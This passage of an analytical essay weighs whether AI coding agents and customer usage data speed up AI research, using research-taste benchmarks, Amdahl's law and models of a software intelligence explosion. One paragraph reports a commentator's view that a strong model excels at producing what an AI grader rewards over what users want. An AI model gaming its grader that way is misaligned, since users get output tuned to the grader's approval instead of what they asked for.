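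Part of the problem is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Training on users' requests might cause this bias, because a coding assistant earns approval by doing exactly what someone asked, whereas a research adviser sometimes has to say that the question is a poor one.

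*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points when it disagreed with them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence against that possibility. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind ratings by experts, the AI proposals trailed the real papers most on expected success. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than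 opportunities people had overlooked.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that models lack only the ability to choose a research direction. In *IdeaTaste*, the models could name the topics that researchers would pursue, and their main difficulty was turning a topic into a workable plan. But naming many plausible topics is easier than deciding which one should get a month of scarce hardware, and *IdeaTaste* does not test that decision.

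One METR task asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which required both a good idea and a workable plan. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why measurable work is easier

A model can excel at optimizing code and still judge proposals poorly, because the optimization task lets it test ideas and see which ones work. The automated researchers tried roughly 150 methods for each behavior. If only 2% of an agent's ideas work, 150 attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, compared with 2% if it has to choose a single idea in advance. At half an hour of training each, 150 attempts take 75 GPU-hours. If each attempt took a month, running them one after another would take more than 12 years.

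This may explain a surprising result from Chen and colleagues, who compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's written idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not help. When an agent can run so many experiments, it can recover quickly from a poor starting point. The result is weak evidence about research in which a team can make only two or three attempts.

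Measurable tasks are also easier to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have deliberately used reinforcement learning. For research proposals, the reward would have to come from slow experiments or from people's opinions, which are noisy. Researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed with one another 53% of the time before discussion, 3 points above chance. Among confident judgments after discussion, agreement was 68%, or 18 points above chance. The data needed grow with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, so a model would need roughly 36 times as many initial judgments as confident judgments made after discussion to learn the same amount.

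A strong optimizer can make poor judgment worse, because it finds whatever its grader rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is only one commentator's impression.

### What customers' sessions can teach

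Almost all of this evidence suggests that coding ability helps research, but none of the tests shows that models learned their research skills from customers. Models do best at tasks with automatic scores, for which a laboratory can create its own training exercises, and worst at judging proposals, which customers seldom ask a coding assistant to do.

Interpretation is the most promising middle case, because many customers use agents to analyze data. Suppose a shop owner asks why sales fell in March, and the agent blames a price increase. If the owner finds this plausible and moves on, the session would count as a success by Cursor's measures, even if the real cause was a broken checkout page. For the agent to learn from the session, someone would have to reverse the price increase, see whether sales recovered, and report the result, but a customer who is satisfied with the explanation has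 no reason to do this.

The sessions in Anthropic's next-step test contain much better feedback. Each of the 129 detours includes a researcher's wrong turn, the evidence available at the time and the route that eventually worked. A laboratory can build exercises from such records of its own staff's work. Customers who do machine learning research could supply similar records, but as noted earlier, frontier companies have strong reasons to keep their sessions out of an outside vendor's training data.

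Feedback on whole proposals could also come from outside coding. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a major conference, and labeled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. The collection is meant for testing models, but training on similar data would give a model more practice at judging research than repairing web forms would.

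Customers' sessions might still help indirectly. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that research taste may be improving as a by-product of general ability, without developers training for it directly. If general ability grows partly through coding sessions, some of the benefit would reach research. Developers could test this in the controlled experiment proposed earlier by comparing the *TasteVal* multipliers of the copies trained with and without session logs. The same coding agent would run the experiments for both copies, so a difference could not come merely from one copy writing better code.

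### How much the slow parts limit the gain

If agents speed up some kinds of research work and not others, the remaining work increasingly determines the pace. Let s be the share of the total time that agents accelerate, and k the factor by which they accelerate it. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here 1 − s is the time that the unaccelerated work still takes, and s/k is the time that the accelerated work now takes. Anthropic calls this relationship Amdahl's law, its name in computing. A k of 10 is close to the speedup in Anthropic's example of the crashed training jobs, where two hours replaced two to three working days.

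| Share accelerated (s) | k = 10 | k = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If agents do half the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. Making the agents another ten times faster raises that speedup only to 2.0, whereas a tenfold speedup on nine-tenths of the work raises it to 5.3. Once agents write code quickly, a laboratory therefore gains more from agents that can do other kinds of work than from faster programming.

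Much of the remaining work is waiting for experiments, which are limited by computing power. Suppose a project takes 100 days, made up of 40 days of programming and repairs, 40 days of running experiments, and 20 days of interpreting results and deciding what to do. If agents do the programming and repairs ten times as fast, the project takes 64 days, a speedup of about 1.6. Better programming can also make the experiments themselves run faster, but a training program that is already efficient can be sped up much less than the starting code in Anthropic's test.

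Better taste also reduces the waiting, because a good researcher needs fewer experiments. If the multiplier of 2.3 from *TasteVal* applied to the whole project, the experiments would take 17 days instead of 40, and the project would take about 41. Withholding the score roughly halved the multiplier for Opus 5.0. If the same happened here, the multiplier would be 1.15 and the project would take 59 days. Research taste therefore matters much more to a laboratory with scarce hardware than one would expect from its small share of the working day.

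The formula assumes that each stage waits for the previous one, but researchers can work on another project while an experiment runs. The projects then compete for the same processors. If each project needs 10,000 processor-hours and the laboratory has 100,000 available each day, it can finish at most ten projects a day, however fast its agents write code. Only more hardware, more efficient experiments or better choices of what to run can raise that limit.

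Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, and that people could concentrate on setting directions, a small fraction of the work, while Claude handles the rest. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

With k at 10, agents have to accelerate only 56% of the work to double the speed of research, and 74% to triple it. They could do either while people still chose all the research directions. To make research ten times faster at the same k, agents would have to accelerate everything, including the choice of directions and the time that experiments take to run.

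## What the coding case shows about research automation and wide deployment

AI laboratories already use their models to build the next ones, and METR tentatively attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. This meets half of the fourth premise but does not establish the other half, that the gains compound, because a laboratory could double its speed and then stay at that pace. Customers' coding sessions matter to this process only if they supply something the laboratory cannot produce itself.

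### Wide deployment and learning on the job

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the economic case for wide deployment in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. By their estimate, research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labor productivity since 1988, and the country spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. An AI that could do both kinds of work would therefore create more value in ordinary jobs. They also expect many ordinary jobs to be automated before research, because research takes more than reasoning. Of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, they judged that only 6 require just reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

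This argument applies poorly to AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett instead argue that experiments supply data that extra thinking cannot replace. Even so, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who debated him, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

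Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expected deployment to matter for a different reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that people become capable mainly through experience on the job, and that such experience would also drive AI's progress once it reached human level. Agents would do many kinds of work, and a central model would absorb what they learned. He called this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion. To illustrate what current models lack, he described a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A company could train a model to do that, but it could hardly build a training pipeline for every small task in every laboratory, whereas a new employee needs only a few corrections to learn such a task.

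By this standard, online RL is not yet learning on the job. Composer's weights change after billions of tokens from many users, so one programmer's correction has almost no effect, and everyone gets the same new version.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the leading reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton expect AI to learn much more from experience than from human writing. They want rewards that measure an action's consequences, such as a student's exam results, instead of an expert's judgment of the action beforehand. Human feedback qualifies if the person has experienced the consequences, for example by tasting a cake before rating it. Cursor's keep rate roughly fits this description, because a programmer has usually had a chance to run the code before deciding whether to keep it.

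But Silver and Sutton's approach does not require millions of users. One of their examples, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. They also suggest that users' satisfaction could adjust how a reward combines measurements from the environment, so that a little human data guides a lot of autonomous learning. This resembles the two loops that Lee Robinson described at Cursor, where feedback determines what the model should practice and simulated tasks provide most of the practice.

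### Research automation, and Patel's change of mind

The most detailed argument for a software-only intelligence explosion is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. Their argument starts when AI can do every task in AI research. Laboratories could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Each software improvement would make those automated researchers more capable or reduce the compute they need, so the same hardware would do more research.

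Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guess that the explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but give only about a 20% chance to more than ten years. Customers play no direct part in this scenario. Eth and Davidson count better training data as a software improvement, which assumes that automated researchers can obtain the data they need.

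Patel moved toward this view in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in the fall of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They progressed this far without showing that they could ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this kind of problem-solving will be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics, because laboratories want methods that measurably work and care little about theory for its own sake.

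His earlier essay called it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. A commenter replied that the researcher would only have to speed up the usual process. If learning on the job were still 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, good coding agents might cut the wait to one to three years. The results in mathematics make this reply more plausible, although they come from problems that somebody had already stated precisely.

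### What people have concluded from Cursor

Cursor plays little part in these arguments. Eth and Davidson wrote in early 2025, as did Silver and Sutton, before Cursor described online RL for Tab. Patel's December 2025 essay discusses learning from deployment at length but does not mention the company. Those who have drawn conclusions from Cursor's method are mostly engineers and industry analysts.

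RLinf called Tab the first successful use of online RL to improve a production service. This claim concerns whether the method works and has no bearing on research automation. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* cites Cursor and Windsurf as companies that can train competitive models without a laboratory's resources because they have good user data. This applies only to the later stages of training, since Cursor's Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5 and another company had paid for most of the pretraining. In an interview on the Latent Space podcast, Ashvin Nair of Cursor discussed Composer's frequent updates alongside continual learning, which the podcast calls "the missing paradigm shift".

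Khazi (2026) reached a much less favorable conclusion in a July post on X about the Cursor deal. Khazi thinks that data from real use probably helps in the stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but that users' requests are too vague and their codebases change too much for reinforcement learning itself. Composer's A/B test suggests that online RL can work despite both problems, though the gains were small. Khazi's preference for synthetic tasks matches Cursor's approach to Composer 2.5, released in May.

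### Three readings of the coding case

Coding supports the research-automation view if a laboratory can get the experience it needs from its own staff and exercises. Its engineers write software all day, so they can find an agent's faults without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt it. But the laboratory also has to know what to aim for, which was Cindy Wu's objection to Patel's essay. Wu thinks that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that models cannot game, and that this takes data and environments.

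Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research has good measures of its own, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also describes his study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it, which didn't require customers. This answer is convincing for pretraining but less so for agents, because no measure of text prediction shows whether a programmer wanted `mean` to return zero or an error.

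Someone who favors wide deployment can point out that Tab handles 400 million requests a day and that Grok 4.5 trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. If models need this much use in one of their strongest fields, they will presumably need wide deployment in others too. But the quantities are this large partly because an accept or a reject carries very little information, far less than a researcher's explanation of a wrong turn. In December 2025, Patel himself expected diminishing returns. He thought the first thousand consultant agents would learn a lot, but the millionth would seldom meet anything important that the others had missed. He also observed that earlier advantages from user data had not let any one company pull ahead.

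The companies with the leading coding models all have large numbers of users, so another possible explanation for why the race stays close is that each of them has enough data from use. Nobody has shown that a laboratory with no customers could keep up, or how many customers would be enough.

The coding case may also favor neither view. If simulated training accounts for most of the progress, coding advanced quickly because computers can easily check code, and customers and internal use were both secondary. Silver and Sutton give a reason to doubt this, arguing that an improving agent soon outgrows any fixed procedure for generating exercises. Robinson told AI Engineer that tests need replacing once models score around 90%. Real use is a good source of harder tasks, but not the only one, because agents now build exercises themselves, as they did for Grok 4.5.

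This third reading lends some support to Eth and Davidson's scenario. If simulation can replace customers, a laboratory can automate its research without a large market, as the scenario requires. Only the narrower claim that coding leads because experience from real use feeds into research would then be wrong.

The two main views also answer partly different questions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities that help improve AI from broad ones useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while a data shortage holds back broad ones. In that case, Erdil and Barnett could be right about where most of the economic value will come from but wrong about where the acceleration will start.

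### When gains compound

Eth and Davidson describe the feedback with one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the cumulative research effort on it doubles. Each doubling of software means the same hardware can do twice as much research.

Suppose r is 0.7. Each software doubling then requires 1/0.7, or 1.43, doublings of total effort, which multiplies the total by 2^1.43, or 2.69. Each doubling therefore takes 2.69 times as much new work as the one before. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the latest doubling has also doubled the effective workforce, so the time grows by only 2.69/2, or 1.35. In general, each doubling takes

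2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes, as Eth and Davidson do in their example, that the first doubling takes a month. Five doublings make the software 32 times as productive.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings | Next five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | 44 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 2.3 months |
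| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | About a week |

When r is below 1, progress slows down, but it can still be very fast for a while. At r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times as productive in under a year. When r is above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time (about nine months for r = 1.2), so r cannot stay above 1. It has to fall toward zero as software approaches the limits of the hardware, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

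Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates from Epoch AI of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard problem in logic. For image recognition, which they consider most relevant, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowdown and explosion. They adjust upward because these figures leave out improvements made after pretraining and gains in what models can do at all. Accounting for each might double r. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

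Estimates of r depend heavily on how training efficiency is measured. In figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, published estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient range from about 3 times to 10 times a year. If research effort triples each year, roughly as fast as laboratories' staff and chips have been growing, r is 1 at the low end of that range and about 2.1 at the high end. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses an intermediate estimate of efficiency growth, in which the computing power needed for training halves about every 4.5 months.

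All these values assume that AI does the whole job. People still do part of it, so the feedback is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared. They also find that this figure has been rising.

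In a model of this kind, feedback at 9/15, or 0.6, of the threshold makes long-run progress 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as growth in staff and hardware alone would. A laboratory's own agents could therefore speed up its progress considerably, but that progress would still depend on adding people and chips. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic is compatible with feedback below or above the threshold.

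As AI takes over more of the work, the feedback may strengthen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways this can happen. Better technology makes AI cheaper to use for tasks it already does, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If each 1% of progress shrinks that share by 0.5%, doubling the technology reduces it from 20% to about 14%. Training on accepted edits would mostly have the first effect, because it improves a model at work it can already do, but automating research also requires shrinking the share that only people can do.

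### Whether labor can replace computing power

A software-only explosion holds hardware fixed while automated research labor grows enormously. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula, with labor L and computing power C given equal weight,

research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If both start at 1 and σ is 0.7, ten times as much labor multiplies output by 2.4, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 3.7, and unlimited labor would multiply it by only 5. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett take 0.7 from a study of labor and capital in US manufacturing, and conclude that an explosion with the same elasticity would die out before software became ten times as efficient. They acknowledge that AI research may differ from manufacturing.

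Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their main model suggested that labor can easily replace computing power. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the leading models, σ came out near zero, which would mean that extra labor alone achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

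Much therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Eth and Davidson expect researchers to learn a lot from small ones. They note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, though they concede that this helps less if only experiments close to the size of the best models are informative.

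Erdil and Barnett also argued that programming tools had already automated much of research without dramatic acceleration. METR's measurement at Anthropic has since weakened that argument, but the measurement cannot determine the value of σ because Anthropic's hardware was growing too.

### User experience as an input

The same reasoning applies to experience from users, which grows with the market and which a laboratory cannot create by running more automated researchers. Suppose total user experience doubles once a year, and software cannot double unless user experience does too. Software then doubles at most once a year, however many automated researchers the laboratory has. With r at 1.2, research alone would produce five doublings in four months, but most of that effort would be wasted.

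A milder version gives experience a share w of the inputs to software progress and research the rest, so that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. If experience stopped growing, r would effectively fall to r(1 − w). An r of 1.2 would drop below 1 if w exceeded one-sixth, while an r of 3 would do so only if w exceeded two-thirds. Less dependence on users is therefore enough to prevent an explosion when the feedback is weaker to begin with.

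If user experience keeps growing with the market, software growth settles into a steady pace. With r at 1.2 and w at 25%, software doubles three times for each doubling of user experience. The table compares this case with the two extremes, again assuming that user experience doubles every year.

| Role of user experience, with r = 1.2 | Long-run pace of software |
|---|---|
| Essential, and nothing replaces it | One doubling a year |
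| A quarter of the inputs, partly replaceable | Three doublings a year |
| Internal use or simulation fully replaces it | Each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last |

The middle case allows fast progress but not an explosion. Three doublings a year, or one every four months, is about as fast as training efficiency has recently been improving.

Simulation removes the limit because it can grow as the software improves. When an agent needs half as much compute, the same hardware can generate twice as many practice sessions. Internal use also helps, but mainly by revealing faults, since the number of employees grows slowly. Simulation and internal use only have to replace the parts of customer use that matter for AI research, which probably exclude most of the variation among customers' codebases.

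The value of wide deployment also depends on how much a company learns from additional users. Patel suspected that this value follows a power law in the number of agents at work. If the exponent were 0.1, a company with 2 million users would learn only about twice as much as a laboratory with 2,000 employees, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. If the exponent were 0.5, it would learn about 32 times as much. Nobody has published the actual exponent for coding sessions.

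On current evidence, w for AI research is probably small, because simulated training seems to account for most of the growth in what coding agents can do. It could be much larger for work such as nursing or sales, where no test can easily check the result. Coding is a poor guide to how soon those fields will change, because simulated training can replace customers more easily in coding than in any other field.

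Customers may speed up research more by paying for hardware than by providing sessions to train on. Cunningham and colleagues include both effects. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips and data to improve the next models. For acceleration to sustain itself, the combined strength of all the feedback loops has to exceed 1. If AI's direct help with research contributes 0.6, these economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.4. Wide deployment could then make acceleration self-sustaining even if the company never trained on customers' sessions. But that acceleration would no longer come from software alone, and it would have to wait for factories to make the chips.

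### Fast cycles and compounding cycles

Cursor can produce a new Composer checkpoint every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, but such a short cycle is no reason to expect that the gain from each update will stay the same. If every update improved the model by 0.1%, it would be 5.7 times as good after a year. If the gains shrank over time, the total improvement would be smaller.

A model of fixed size can improve only up to a limit on a given reward. Suppose each update closes 1% of the remaining gap between the model and that limit. The model would close 63% of the original gap after 100 updates, or three weeks, and more than 99% after 500 updates, or about 15 weeks. Updating every hour would only bring the model to the same limit sooner.

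The ceiling can move because programmers bring harder tasks as agents improve, and new software libraries appear. Frequent updates help Composer keep up, which is useful to customers. Keeping up differs from compounding, in which one improvement makes the next easier.

Progress can accelerate even if a laboratory releases only one model a year, provided each model speeds up research on its successor by more than that research has become harder. At Cursor, this could happen through the judges and reward models derived from its best model. Online RL could contribute if it improved Composer's ability to write exercises or find bugs in training code. Cursor's published results show only that users kept slightly more of Composer's edits.

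A compounding cycle can still stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training until another part limits overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. The improved part can also reach its own limit. For example, a GPU program that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Coding agents are likely to produce such spurts because they are best at steps whose results can be timed or tested.

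Cursor would have to measure how long successive improvements of equal size take, with staff and computing power held constant, to show that its gains compound. Its recent progress cannot provide that measurement because the company gained access to SpaceX's data centers between Composer 2 and Grok 4.7. Robinson says the extra capacity let Cursor do several large training runs at once.
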